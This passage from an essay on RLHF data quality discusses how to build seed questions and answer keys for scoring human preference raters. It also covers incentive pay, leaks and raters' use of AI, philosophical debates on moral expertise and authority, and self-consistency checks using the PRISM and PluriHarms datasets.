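| Code and mathematics | Two programs sort a list, and one crashes if the list is empty | Ability to follow exact reasoning |
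| Planted defects | Two copies of a reply, one with an added sentence that contradicts its opening | Close reading |
| Forecasts | Two replies put the chance of an interest rate cut next month at 20% and 70% | Judgment under uncertainty |
| Specialist panel | Two replies on combining two medicines, which five pharmacists ranked the same way | Agreement with specialists |

Factual questions are the easiest to mark. *A Good Talk Does not Look Like a Summary, It Teaches You!* required people to answer at least seven of ten background questions about each research paper correctly before they judged videos about it. A language model drafted the answer key and the researchers checked it. With only ten questions, the pass mark separates people imprecisely. Someone who knows 60% of such material would pass 38% of the time, and someone who knows 80% would fail 12% of the time. Knowing the background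 also doesn't guarantee that a person can judge explanations well. Zhang and colleagues found that errors play a part in only a minority of raters' disagreements about everyday chats, so a test of factual knowledge leaves out most of what divides raters.

For code questions, a computer can produce the answer key by running both programs, though the key is only as thorough as the tests. Skill at comparing programs should carry over to other comparisons that depend on a chain of exact steps. It is less likely to help someone choose the clearer of two explanations for a beginner.

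Planted defects are probably the most practical source. Organisers can make them in any subject, in the same format as the real work, and can adjust the difficulty by making the defect more or less subtle. For instance, they could insert a web link that doesn't work, to catch the habit that Bai and colleagues noticed in their raters. But raters may learn to look for the kind of defect that organisers plant and neglect everything else. The supposedly sound copy may also contain a worse mistake that nobody noticed.

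No answer key exists when a rater answers a forecasting question, so none can leak, but marking the answer by the outcome is noisy. In the interest rate example, suppose the true chance of a cut is 30%. The 20% forecast is the better one, but the outcome favours the other whenever a cut happens, so a perfect judge would be marked right only 70% of the time. Assessing a rater therefore takes more forecasting questions than factual ones, and some answers will arrive after a six-week labelling contract has ended.

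Cases decided by specialists come closest to open-ended comparisons, because specialists can weigh accuracy, clarity and usefulness together. The answer key can then be no better than the panel's judgment. In the values project, two native speakers judged each text and a third settled disagreements, and the organisers replaced any text on which the two could not be reconciled. Replacing those texts makes the key cleaner but removes the hardest cases. Sometimes the developer acts as the specialist. *Llama 2*, Meta's 2023 report on its language models, describes screening raters partly on their agreement with the company's quality criteria and its guidelines on sensitive topics. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) notes that these tests were for people who wrote example answers, and that nobody outside Meta knows whether preference raters took them. A high score on such a test shows that a person can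 follow the company's instructions. When specialists disagree about values rather than facts, adding more specialists won't produce a key.

### Whether the skill carries over

The Prolific experiment is the most direct evidence that seed scores predict the quality of preference labels, but its seed questions closely resembled the comparisons they were used to predict. Like the two seed questions, the seven other comparisons had clear answers, since the researchers kept only pairs on which a reward model gave the recorded choice a probability above 90%. All nine were about safety, and people answered them in one sitting. Much of the gap between high and low scorers could come from differences in attention, in which case the experiment would be weak evidence of who judges well when both answers are decent.

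Zheng and Zhang's results have a similar limit. They drew their seed and target questions at random from the same tests, and they warn that the weights may not generalise if the seed questions don't match the targets. Their simulated specialists show how badly a score can mislead when skill in one subject goes with weakness in another. But Zheng and Zhang built that pattern into the simulation, so it isn't evidence of how human skill is distributed.

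Seed questions are needed because open-ended comparisons have no answer key, which also makes it hard to measure whether skill on seed questions transfers to those comparisons. Organisers could get partial evidence by giving the same people several kinds of seed question. If those who spot planted defects also forecast well and agree with specialist panels, a general skill is a reasonable explanation, and it may extend to open-ended comparisons. If the scores are unrelated, there is no basis for applying a weight from one kind of question to labels of another kind.

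That comparison needs long tests. With 20 questions of each kind and the spread of ability assumed above, noise alone would reduce a perfect correlation between two skills to about 0.41. A low correlation on short tests is therefore weak evidence that the skills are separate.

Until someone runs such a study, the cautious policy is to use seed weights only on comparisons that resemble the seed questions. A rater's score on code questions could set the weight of their code labels, while labels on poems or condolence letters keep equal weight.

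### Paying for good work

Developers can also use seed scores to set pay, which may improve the labels before anyone weights them. *How Humans Help LLMs* treats this as a contract problem in which a company wants careful work but cannot see how careful each rater is. Careful work takes effort, and each further improvement takes more effort as the work gets closer to perfect. The company chooses a pay rule based on n checked labels, and the rater then chooses the level of care that best balances pay against effort.

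Liu, Wang and colleagues compare two simple rules for paying raters. One pays a fixed bonus to anyone who passes enough checks, and the other pays a little more for every check passed. They measure how far each rule falls short of an ideal in which the company sees the rater's care directly. As the number of checks n grows, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) for the fixed bonus and 1/n for the per-check payment. Quadrupling the number of checks therefore cuts the shortfall to a little under half with the fixed bonus and to a quarter with the per-check payment.

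The bonus does worse because raters adjust to it. As the number of checks grows, a careful rater becomes almost certain to pass, and can work a bit less carefully and still be very likely to pass. Raters' scores therefore fall toward the pass mark, where luck decides who gets the bonus. Raters dislike that risk, so the company has to pay them extra to accept it. Clearer checks reduce the shortfall under both rules, which is another reason to choose questions with certain answers.

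The follow-up extends the result on bonuses to a wider range of tests. It also shows that a pass mark lets the company hold raters close to a chosen standard, while the gradual rule gives it less control over how much care they take. These are mathematical results about a rater who knows the rules and calculates well, and nobody has shown that real raters behave this way. Bonuses also affect effort rather than knowledge, so a rater without medical training may read a medical answer twice and still misjudge it.

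### Gaming, leaks and AI help

Once scores affect pay or influence, raters have a reason to find the test questions. Checco, Bates and Demartini show in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* that colluding workers can exploit the limited size of a gold question set. Small pools are easy to expose when only one rater labels each ordinary pair, because any item that two raters have seen must be a test. If the pool has 50 questions and each rater gets 20, two raters will share eight on average. With 1,000 questions, they will share fewer than one. Giving some ordinary pairs to several raters also helps hide the tests.

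Organisers can use the results to check whether a question has leaked. If 70% of raters used to get a question right and 90 of the next 100 do, the jump is more than four standard errors. If other questions show no such change, the most likely explanation is that the answer has leaked, and the organisers should retire the question.

Questions also go out of date even when nobody cheats. The right answer to a question about a serving minister changes, and anyone can look up the answer to a forecasting question once the event has happened. Pairs of answers written by an old language model stop resembling the raters' actual work as models improve, because raters now have to choose between two much better answers.

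Raters' use of AI is the hardest of these problems. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites a survey in which 34% of Prolific participants said they used language models for open-ended questions. Countermeasures such as disabling copy and paste and showing the text as an image reduce the practice but don't end it. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* banned AI use and ran software that blocked known browser agents and flagged anyone who selected and copied text. Choosing between A and B takes less effort than writing an answer, so fewer people may ask a chatbot, but those who do leave no prose that might reveal it.

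Seed questions with clear, checkable answers can give extra weight to raters who use language models, because models handle those questions best. The best single model in Zheng and Zhang's tests got about 94% of the easier multiple-choice questions right. A rater who pasted such questions into that model would get a log-odds weight of about 2.7, against 1.1 for an honest rater who got 75% right. If that rater then used the model for everything, the model's preferences would count about two and a half times as much as the honest rater's, and the developer would not know that they came from a model.

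*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment with 410 annotators on tasks with several reasonable answers. People who saw a language model's suggestion worked no faster, but they felt more confident and often adopted the suggestion, which significantly changed the mix of labels. Specialists who start from a model's draft when writing an answer key could be influenced in the same way, and the key may then reward raters for agreeing with the model.

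One way to detect raters who rely on AI models is to include some questions that current models get wrong and specialists get right. A rater who does well elsewhere but repeatedly gives the models' wrong answers on these is probably using a model. Newer models may soon get these questions right, so the organisers would have to keep testing and replacing them.

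## What counts as a right answer to a value-laden question

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether to move her father into a care home, which she promised him years ago she would never do. He now has dementia and wanders at night, and she is worn out. Reply A argues that neither of them foresaw this when she made the promise, and advises her to choose a home. Reply B argues that the promise still obliges her to try everything else first, and gives a detailed weekly plan for paid help in his own house. B also falsely states that her public health insurer will pay for carers around the clock.

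Before organisers can use this comparison as a seed question, they need a way to decide which reply is better. They could rely on the developer's judgment, a survey, or a panel of specialists. They could also grade only the factual claims, check each rater's answer against the one that rater gives after longer reflection, or wait to see how things turn out for the family. These methods can produce different answers for the same pair of replies, and a high score means something different under each.

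### The developer's own answer

The simplest answer key is the developer's own preference. OpenAI used it to choose the raters for InstructGPT, an early language model trained on human feedback. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the researchers marked a set of prompts and replies as sensitive or not, and measured how often each candidate agreed with them. They also ranked replies themselves and compared the candidates' rankings with theirs. Candidates then wrote answers to delicate prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7, and said for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to identify sensitive speech. The researchers had soft cut-offs of 75% agreement and a writing grade of 6, but used their judgment to make the final choice. They hired about 40 contractors.

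A high score on such a test shows that a person can predict the researchers' answers. OpenAI did not claim more than that. The paper states that the model was aligned to "our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", and does not claim that the researchers, the raters or the company's customers are the right source of preferences.

A company's policy is the right answer key for some purposes, such as finding raters who can apply a particular tone or rule on refusals. But the key changes whenever the policy does. OpenAI told raters to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness while it was collecting training labels, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A rater who chose B for its detailed plan might have been right under the first instruction and wrong under the second, with no change in the quality of their judgment.

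Developers also disagree among themselves. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), which describes an earlier OpenAI project, reports that raters agreed with researchers on 77% of comparisons between summaries, while researchers agreed with each other on only 73%, give or take 4 points. A typical researcher marked against a colleague's answers would therefore have scored close to InstructGPT's 75% cut-off, possibly below it. Taking the majority choice of three raters increased agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Leaving out raters with lower agreement rates did not help, which suggests that weighting raters by their agreement with staff may not help much either.

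*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) had already warned that such comparisons have no unambiguous right answer, especially when the two texts are similar. Its researchers gave the labelling company about 100 of their own comparisons as a guide. They also called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same people who trained it, because good results show only that the model fits those people's judgments. A developer who writes the answer key and then grades the finished model by the same preferences has a similar problem, because the model will score well whether or not those preferences were sound.

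### What laboratories disclosed in 2025 and 2026

Companies have largely stopped reporting on their raters, so outsiders know much less about current screening tests than about InstructGPT's. *Decoding Alignment*, a survey of the public documents of six model families, found that OpenAI published nothing further on how it hires and screens raters for GPT-4 or its successors up to GPT-5, released in August 2025. Anthropic's May 2025 document for Claude 4 describes in general terms how data platforms manage the workers who choose between outputs. Stanford's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) reports that AI companies averaged 40 out of 100 on a broader transparency index and were opaque about subjects including training data.

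OpenAI publishes the behaviour it wants in its Model Spec, which it described in 2026 as a shared framework for training, evaluation and governance. Anyone can use a public document like this to mark the same seed questions, which makes the developer's answer key easier to check. However, the Model Spec does not show how OpenAI screens its raters, and people can interpret the same rule differently.

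OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) shows how much room for interpretation the Model Spec leaves. The company built a "Model Spec Ranker", a language model that ranks replies according to the Spec, and asked about 1,000 people to rank the same replies by their own preferences. On average, people agreed with the ranker about 80% of the time. They disagreed with it mostly on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI acknowledges that the Spec leaves many cases open and that a different underlying model might rank the replies differently. If the ranker's output were used as the answer key for a test of raters, people would lose marks mainly on contested subjects, and some of those marks would depend on which underlying model was used.

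### The factual parts of the judgment

Whether the insurer pays for round-the-clock carers doesn't depend on anyone's values. Many value-laden comparisons contain factual claims like this, and organisers can mark them separately. A rater who catches the error in B has shown knowledge, or at least a habit of checking, that matters to the moral choice, because a plan the family can't afford isn't a real alternative to a care home.

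A rater may notice the error in B and still prefer B because they think the advice about the promise matters more, so the error alone doesn't make A the better reply overall. Marking that rater wrong would mistake a view about promises for carelessness. Organisers can avoid this by asking separately which reply contains a false statement and which gives better advice if the rater ignores that statement. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, recommends splitting judgments into separate dimensions and cites evidence that rating each aspect works better than giving one overall rating.

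*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* notes that values are entangled with many facts, and that nobody can cleanly separate the two when building a model. Whether B's plan is "safe enough" depends partly on how often people with dementia fall at home, and partly on how much risk is worth taking to keep a promise. A high factual score is a good reason to give a rater more weight on the insurance claim, but a much weaker reason to do so on the promise.

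### What a population thinks

Organisers could instead survey the public and ask raters to predict the result. Suppose 62% of adults prefer A. A rater who predicts 60% has done well, and one who predicts 90% has done badly. Raters don't have to share the majority's view to predict it, so someone who would keep the promise whatever the consequences can still get full marks. If organisers asked for personal preferences and marked A as correct, they would fail 38% of the public for holding a minority opinion. A random sample of 1,000 people would give the true share to within about 3 percentage points, which is accurate enough for most seed questions.

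A high score shows that a rater knows what people in that population think. Surveys are too expensive to run for every comparison, so raters who accurately predict the answers to the surveyed questions could stand in for the public on the rest.

The wording of the survey matters. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* gives the example of a trust game, in which one player hands money to another, who decides how much to return. In some communities, returning at least half may be the correct thing to do. Researchers could learn this by asking earlier players how much a person should return, but not by asking how much most people do return. Similarly, many people may have broken promises like the daughter's while believing they shouldn't have.

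Organisers also have to choose which population to survey. Adults in general, people who have cared for a parent and people with early dementia could all give different answers. *Label from Somewhere* (2026) argues that pooled labels already push models toward what "most people" prefer and away from what particular users and communities value. If a survey defines its population clearly, readers can at least see which choice the organisers made.

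Even a perfect survey would measure opinion, and majorities can be wrong. *Justice After Identity* (2026) argues that people's preferences are relevant evidence for alignment but not its final standard. On that view, someone still has to weigh the preferences, settle conflicts and distinguish legitimate differences from preventable harm. The paper also warns that one moderate answer can hide several clusters of people with incompatible values. A 51% to 49% result from such a survey would reliably show how divided people are, but it would barely help anyone decide which reply is better.

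### A panel of specialists

A panel for the care-home question might include a doctor who treats dementia, a social worker, a philosopher and two people who have looked after a parent. The organisers could give them the correct insurance rules and a day to argue, then hold a vote. A high score would mean that a rater working alone tends to reach the same conclusions as informed people who have discussed the question.

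Some of the agreement on such a panel may come from a shared vocabulary. For *The Moralization Corpus* (2025), five people used the same detailed instructions to judge whether each of 150 texts contained moralizing. Two student assistants with a few months' experience answered yes for 23–24% of the texts. Three researchers who had worked on the project for more than a year averaged 38%, and agreed with each other more than the students did. This is probably because the project's definition of moralizing was broader than the everyday one. If the researchers' answers were treated as correct, the students would score lower for using the word in its ordinary sense.

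Training doesn't reliably produce agreement either. *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026) finds low to moderate agreement among 23 trained annotators who marked which moral values tweets expressed. They only had to recognise values in a text, which should be easier than deciding which values ought to take priority.

### Whether anyone is a moral expert

The doctor on the panel knows more about dementia than most people, but whether anyone on the panel could know more about the promise is an old dispute. Plato thought that political authority belongs with those best able to use it wisely and justly. In the nineteenth century, John Stuart Mill proposed giving educated citizens extra votes, partly because he thought institutions should recognise that some opinions are worth more than others. Estlund, in *Why Not Epistocracy*, a 2003 essay on rule by the wise, gives a simple argument that moral knowledge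 must vary. He argues that if some political outcomes are better than others, then some citizens are surely better, or at least less bad, at recognising and promoting the better ones.

In the care-home case, the argument is that some people have thought more carefully about promises, know more about how families live with dementia, and are less likely to overlook the father's interests. It would be strange if none of this improved their advice.

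Some critics deny that moral expertise exists, because moral judgments express feelings and feelings can't be mistaken. Others accept that moral experts may exist but doubt that people can agree on who they are. Estlund notes that someone can deny that the pope has special moral knowledge without being crazy or vicious, even if the pope does have it. Technical credentials don't solve this problem. In Cato Unbound's *Knowing and Ruling* (2006), Estlund points out that political questions are moral as well as empirical, so his "morally wise mother" might do better overall than a group of economists.

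The difficulty of identifying moral experts matters more to a developer than whether they exist. To test candidates' moral judgment, the organisers would already need an answer key for moral questions. If they instead chose the panel by credentials, they would have to assume that degrees and job titles indicate good moral judgment, but Hemming and colleagues found that credentials did not predict who performed best even on factual questions.

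A larger and more varied panel partly avoids the problem. Estlund credits Aristotle with the point that the wisest person usually decides better together with others than alone, even though adding people lowers the group's average ability. That is a reason to include the carers as well as the philosopher. It also suggests a panel's answer should be more reliable than one specialist's, provided its members discuss the question and don't all share the same blind spot.

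### Hume's true judges

David Hume faces much the same problem with literature in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757). He first sets out the view that "all sentiment is right", because a feeling, unlike an opinion about a fact, refers to nothing beyond itself. On this view, a thousand people can feel differently about a poem without any of them being mistaken. Hume then observes that nobody really accepts this, since anyone who ranked the minor poet John Ogilby with Milton would seem ridiculous. The idea that all tastes are equal seems plausible only when the works being compared are close in quality.

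Hume defines the standard of taste as the "joint verdict" of good critics. Such a critic, whom he calls a "true judge", has delicate taste, practice, experience comparing works, freedom from prejudice, and good sense.

To explain delicacy of taste, Hume retells a story from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste wine from a large cask. One says it is good apart from a slight taste of leather, and the other says it is good apart from a slight taste of iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong.

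The cask of wine in Hume's story works as a seed question with an accidental defect. Hume writes that a good palate "is not tried by strong flavours" but by small amounts of several ingredients mixed together. Easy seed questions reveal little about skill for the same reason. He adds that the kinsmen would have been just as skilled if nobody had emptied the cask, but much less able to convince anyone.

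The story also shows the limits of such a test. The key proved that the kinsmen could detect leather and iron, but not how much a trace of leather should count against an otherwise good wine. In the care-home example, a rater who catches the false insurance claim shows this kind of delicacy, but may still give the promise too much or too little weight.

Critics have long accused Hume of arguing in a circle. In his account, good works are the ones that true judges approve of, but true judges seem to be the people who respond correctly to good works. Organisers who weight feedback providers by judgment quality face the same problem if they need to know which replies are good before they can find the judges, because they then can't rely on those judges to find out.

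The charge is only partly right. Organisers can check whether a person has practised and compared many works, or can detect small ingredients, without knowing which poem is better. Good sense and freedom from prejudice are harder to check independently, especially on moral questions. Someone who thinks that old promises bind may see a person who dismisses them as careless about duty, and that person may see the first as blindly following convention, so each would rule the other out as a judge.

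Hume also supports the standard by looking for works that people have admired for centuries and in many countries, such as Homer's. Chatbot replies have no comparable record. Hume was also wary of apparent agreement about morals. Speakers of all languages praise justice and condemn vice, but partly because the words themselves imply praise and blame. Writers still differ when they describe particular people. Homer's Ulysses lies readily, while in a later French epic his son takes great risks to avoid lying. Raters may likewise all agree that a reply should be "harmless" but disagree about which of two replies is harmful.

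The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics* notes that Hume's old-fashioned terms have led to conflicting readings. Under any of these readings, his essay is more useful for helping a developer identify what can be tested separately than for producing an answer key.

### The rater's own verdict after time and argument

An answer key can also come from the raters themselves. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggests defining the right answer as the one a person would give with all relevant knowledge, unlimited time to think and a warning about their own biases. The paper calls this reflective equilibrium, a term that in philosophy usually refers to John Rawls's method of adjusting judgments about cases, general principles and background theories until they fit together.

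Organisers could approximate the right answer by having raters judge the same question again under better conditions. A rater first compares two replies about insurance in two minutes, as in ordinary work. A week later, the same rater gets the correct insurance rules, the best arguments for each reply and an hour to decide again. The second verdict becomes the answer key for the first. Hume recommended something similar for literature, because a first reading brings a "flutter or hurry of thought" that confuses the reader's real response.

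A high score means a rater's quick judgments predict their own considered ones. This key improves on the earlier ones because its scores don't depend on whose values the organisers prefer. A rater who ends up favouring the promise and one who ends up favouring the care home can both get full marks.

For the same reason, it can't show which of the two to follow. Irving and Askell expect disagreements between people and between cultures to persist even after full reflection. They suggest that an AI system should then look for an action that is reasonable whichever side is right, or leave the matter for people to discuss further. For the daughter, that might be a reply better than both A and B, such as one recommending a short stay in a home before any permanent decision.

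The considered verdict may not be stable either. Irving and Askell concede that it is unclear whether reflective equilibrium is well defined for real people. A rater's second answer could depend on the order of the arguments or how well they were written. If the arguments come from a persuasive language model, the second answer may be worse than the first. A rater who ignores every argument will always confirm their first choice, so the key also rewards stubbornness, as does scoring people on plain self-consistency. At an hour per question, 20 seed questions would take each rater half a working week.

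### Later regret or outcome

Organisers could also wait a year and ask the daughter whether she regrets her decision. They would then score raters much like forecasters, and a high score would show some ability to predict which advice people will be glad they followed. Many users would probably care more about this ability than about agreement with a panel.

But her answer covers only the choice she made. If she chose the home and regrets it, she might have regretted keeping her father with her even more. One family's outcome also depends a lot on luck, such as whether he falls. To reduce the effect of luck, the developer could give similar users A or B at random and compare the share in each group who have regrets. If 40% of people regretted following A and 30% regretted following B, the developer would need about 350 users in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That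 would produce one seed question, a year late, and many people would object to such an experiment on families in distress.

Regret is also an imperfect measure of whether a decision was right. People often come to accept what they have done, and some feel guilty about choices that were justified. The daughter's regret leaves out her father, who may be the most affected and may no longer be able to say what he thinks. Someone who believes promises bind regardless of results won't accept the outcome as a test.

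### Coyne's three roles for raters

Choosing among these keys depends on why the developer is asking raters in the first place. Coyne distinguishes three reasons.

On the **extension** model, raters extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide, so designers may overrule any label they disagree with. On the **evidence** model, raters tell the designers something they did not know, either about a fact or a community's beliefs. A designer who ignores good evidence is being irrational. On the **authority** model, raters represent the public as a kind of "mini-legislature". Their labels give the designers a reason to act because of who the raters are, whether or not the labels match any independent standard.

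Coyne writes mostly about how to select and check raters, but the distinctions carry over to seed questions and weights.

| What raters provide | Suitable answer key | Suitable basis for weights |
|---|---|---|
| Extension of the designers' judgment | The designers' answers | Agreement with the designers |
| Evidence about a fact | Independently checked facts | Accuracy in that subject |
| Evidence about a community's views | A survey of the community | Skill at predicting the survey, or equal weights in a representative sample |
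| Authority as representatives | None | Equal weights, or weights that make the sample more representative |

Testing feedback providers for competence undercuts their role as authorities, because a test requires a standard that their labels ought to match. Representatives can claim to settle a question because they are a fair sample of the people affected. Suppose a developer draws 100 people at random, gives them seed questions and applies the log-odds rule. If ten people score 90% and the other 90 score 60%, the top ten will hold about 38% of the influence. The developer can no longer say that the public decided, even if the test was accurate and those ten people are wiser.

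This still allows some checks. A person who clicks without reading isn't exercising any authority, and Coyne requires that a representative's verdict on harmfulness still be a reasonable view of harmfulness. Organisers can therefore remove people who fail attention checks, as long as everyone who passes has the same vote. The InstructGPT paper also suggests that when text disproportionately affects a minority group, labels from members of that group might count for more. The extra weight would reflect their greater stake in the text rather than better judgment.

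Some combinations of roles are coherent. In a comparison Coyne takes from Estlund, a jury's verdict carries force both because juries tend to find the truth and because their members are chosen at random. Designers may also want their model to follow the community's standards, and should then choose raters who know those standards well rather than raters who resemble the designers. But raters can't be independent representatives if the developer removes them for disagreeing with its staff.

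Coyne finds that real projects are inconsistent about the role of raters. The InstructGPT project mostly treated raters as extensions of the researchers, yet it asked candidates which groups' sensitivities they understood, which would matter more if raters were providing evidence. Its instructions also asked for "helpful, truthful, and harmless" outputs but did not specify whose idea of harm to use. One rater might then apply company policy, another their own conscience and a third their neighbours' standards, and their labels would disagree for reasons unrelated to skill. Anthropic's early project comes closer to the evidence model, because it let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmful" themselves and did not select them for agreement.

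Coyne is most concerned about developers who say raters have one role but give them another. If a company says that its model reflects the public's values but selects raters for agreeing with its own researchers, it appears to share responsibility for the model's behaviour while keeping control. OpenAI was fairly open about the role it gave participants in its 2025 survey. After collecting the public's rankings, it reviewed proposed changes to the Model Spec internally, adopted some, postponed others and set some aside on grounds of principle or feasibility. In Coyne's terms, the participants supplied evidence but had no authority. OpenAI lists legitimacy among the project's limitations.

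Coyne advises choosing a role for each kind of question. A medication dose is a matter of fact. Whether it is offensive to repeat words from popular songs depends on community standards. Whether a chatbot sounds excited or neutral is largely up to the developer. Coyne would have representatives decide whether it should say who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer, because refusing raises a question of democratic legitimacy even though the election has a known winner.

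The care-home comparison would divide in the same way. Raters can be tested on the insurance claim and on whether people in the daughter's community would find reply A callous. The developer can set the tone. There is no independent answer to whether a chatbot should take sides at all on a family's promises, so the developer has to decide that openly as its own policy or leave it to a representative group to decide.

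### Why knowing better does not entitle anyone to rule

Mill's extra votes for the educated are the political version of a performance weight. Estlund opposes them even though he grants that moral experts may exist and that they would act on what they know. He denies that this alone gives them authority over others. He put the point as "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" in a 2006 debate with the economist Bryan Caplan in Cato Unbound.

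*Why Not Epistocracy* starts from the premise that people who hold political power must be able to justify it on grounds that no one subject to it could reasonably reject. A mistaken objection can still be reasonable, although some objections don't count, such as complaining that an arrangement fails to make you king. Since people can reasonably doubt any particular person's claim to superior moral wisdom, that claim can't justify extra power.

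Education is the hardest case for Estlund, because it would be unreasonable to deny that a well-educated population tends to govern itself better. But it doesn't follow that giving the educated members of a mixed population more votes would lead to better decisions, because they might share some other feature that damages their judgment. If the people who sought education happened to be more racist than the rest, for instance, their prejudice could cancel the benefit of their education. Estlund calls this the demographic objection. It also applies to seed scores, since the best scorers may be skilled and still share a bias that the test doesn't measure.

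Caplan replied in Cato Unbound's *The Bossy Majority* (2006) that majorities also boss people around, and do so without knowing better. In Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006), Estlund accepted that majorities rule people too. He said his question was not rhetorical, since some people can have legitimate authority, but they need a reason beyond expertise. Mulligan goes further than Caplan, arguing that Estlund's standard would rule out every plausible system, including democracy. This is a serious problem for Estlund's argument, and a similar one arises in training. Equal weights also distribute influence, and a user who gets bad advice because careless raters counted as much as careful ones could reasonably object to those weights.

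Other critics look for forms of expert rule that the argument doesn't rule out. *Estlund on Epistocracy* argues that some exist, but also offers a modest argument of its own that greater expertise need not bring greater authority. Bet On It's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* describes Jason Brennan's argument for taking the vote away from uninformed and irrational people. The equivalent for raters would be to drop the worst performers and weight the rest equally. That is easier to defend than giving a few people most of the influence, but someone still has to write the test for incompetence.

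*Authority and Expertise* gives a separate reason for doubt. In a society with many ways of life, citizens may have no reason to make a habit of obeying experts, or may have reason to follow different ones. One daughter might sensibly ask her priest about the promise, and another a social worker. Neither adviser would have authority over both women, and a single panel that set the answer key for every user would have the same problem.

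Estlund's argument has less force here than against a law, because the daughter can ignore the chatbot or ask a different one. It has more force when one company's model gives the same default answer to very many people, and OpenAI describes such defaults as powerful. The argument gives no reason to protect factual errors. Giving a careful rater more weight on the insurance claim doesn't put that rater in charge of anyone's values, but giving the same rater more weight on the promise would need a justification that the seed score can't provide.

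## Scoring raters by their consistency with themselves

A developer can score raters without an answer key by asking them the same thing twice and checking whether their answers match. This needs no specialists or surveys, and, like scoring raters against their own considered verdicts, it doesn't require the developer to take a side on questions about values. However, raters who are consistently wrong will also score well.

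### Ways of asking twice

Organisers can repeat a comparison in a later session, reword it without changing its meaning, or show the same two replies in the opposite order. They can also look for cycles, in which a rater prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Each check detects only some bad habits.

| Check | How often a coin-flipper passes | A bad habit that also passes |
|---|---|---|
| Same pair, same order | 50% | Always choosing the first reply |
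| Same pair, reworded prompt | 50% | Always choosing the first reply |
| Same pair, opposite order | 50% | Always choosing the longer reply |
| Three replies, compared two at a time | 75% | Always choosing the longer reply |

The cycle test is weak because only two of the eight possible combinations of choices form a cycle. A rater who chooses at random still has about a 6% chance of passing the test on all of ten sets of three replies.

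Having raters label some items twice adds little to the cost of a job. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between the original and the repeat, and collecting 15 to 20 repeats per rater. At 50 cents a label, repeating 5% of a 10,000-label job would add $250 to a $5,000 bill.

### What self-agreement implies about accuracy

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants compared pairs of chatbot replies to their own past queries, where only one reply in each pair was written with access to personal information about them. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 pairs again and preferred the same reply 68% of the time. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called one reply "much" better and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly" better, though with so few pairs that gap could be due to chance.

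Self-agreement limits how accurate a rater can be. Suppose a rater picks the right answer with probability p each time, independently. The two answers match if both are right or both are wrong, which has probability

p² + (1 − p)².

The formula gives 68% when p is 80%. If the rater repeats some mistakes, 68% self-agreement implies accuracy below 80%. So no fixed answer key could give raters with 68% self-agreement an average score much above 80%. But the formula also gives 68% when p is 20%, so self-agreement can rule out high accuracy but can't establish it.

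Twenty repeats give only a rough estimate of even this limit. An observed self-agreement of 68% has a 95% range of about 48% to 88%, which puts the limit on accuracy between 50% and 94%.

The score also depends heavily on which items are repeated. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked 82 people which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney, and repeated six of the cases up to 20 times over two weeks. On the three cases where nearly everyone agreed, people departed from their usual choice 1% of the time or less. On the three contested cases, they did so 12–14% of the time. A rater whose repeats are close calls will therefore look worse than one whose repeats are easy, so organisers should repeat the same items for everyone.

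### Inconsistency in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two public datasets. They found pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by 15 points or more on a 100-point scale. They found that 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent in PRISM and 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms.

Many of these gaps are not really inconsistencies. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), several models answer each opening prompt and the rater scores every reply. *PRISM-X* (2026) explains that the rater uses a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" with the numbers hidden. Someone who gives two replies to the same prompt different scores may like one better. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 had identical replies. In 44 of those, the replies also came from the same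 model.

Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these 44 by hand. They labelled 25 as non-attitudes, answers with no preference behind them. One rater scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They labelled 14 as constructed preferences, which people make up on the spot. One rater scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 one time and 54 another, perhaps because it can seem either balanced or evasive. Of the remaining five, four looked like confusion about the task and one like a real but unsettled view.

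The sorting relied partly on the subject of each exchange, so it is weak evidence that greetings produce non-attitudes and controversial questions produce constructed preferences. The raters may also have scored a greeting relative to the other replies on the screen. A rater whose scores vary in this way could still choose consistently between two replies shown side by side.

The PluriHarms figure has a similar problem. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PLURIHARMS*, had 100 people rate how harmful each of 150 prompts was. The 673 observations come from only seven pairs of these prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues expected different scores for four of the pairs. In one of those four, one prompt asked how a school records students' grades and the other asked what personal details it records. By Ghafouri and colleagues' own classification, about 106 of the 240 gaps occurred because raters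 correctly scored the worse prompt higher.

The three pairs that differed only in wording are better evidence. Scores differed by more than 15 points in 29% of these cases and by more than 30 points in 17%. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version of the same request. A reward model trained on such ratings could learn to react to technical vocabulary instead of danger.

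### Consistent or merely strict

Ghafouri and colleagues scored each rater with an inconsistency ratio. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts into harm themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated the variance of each rater's scores within each theme. They divided that variance by the variance expected in random groups of the same rater's scores. A ratio near 1 means that a rater's scores vary about as much within a theme as across random prompts, and a lower ratio counts as more consistent.

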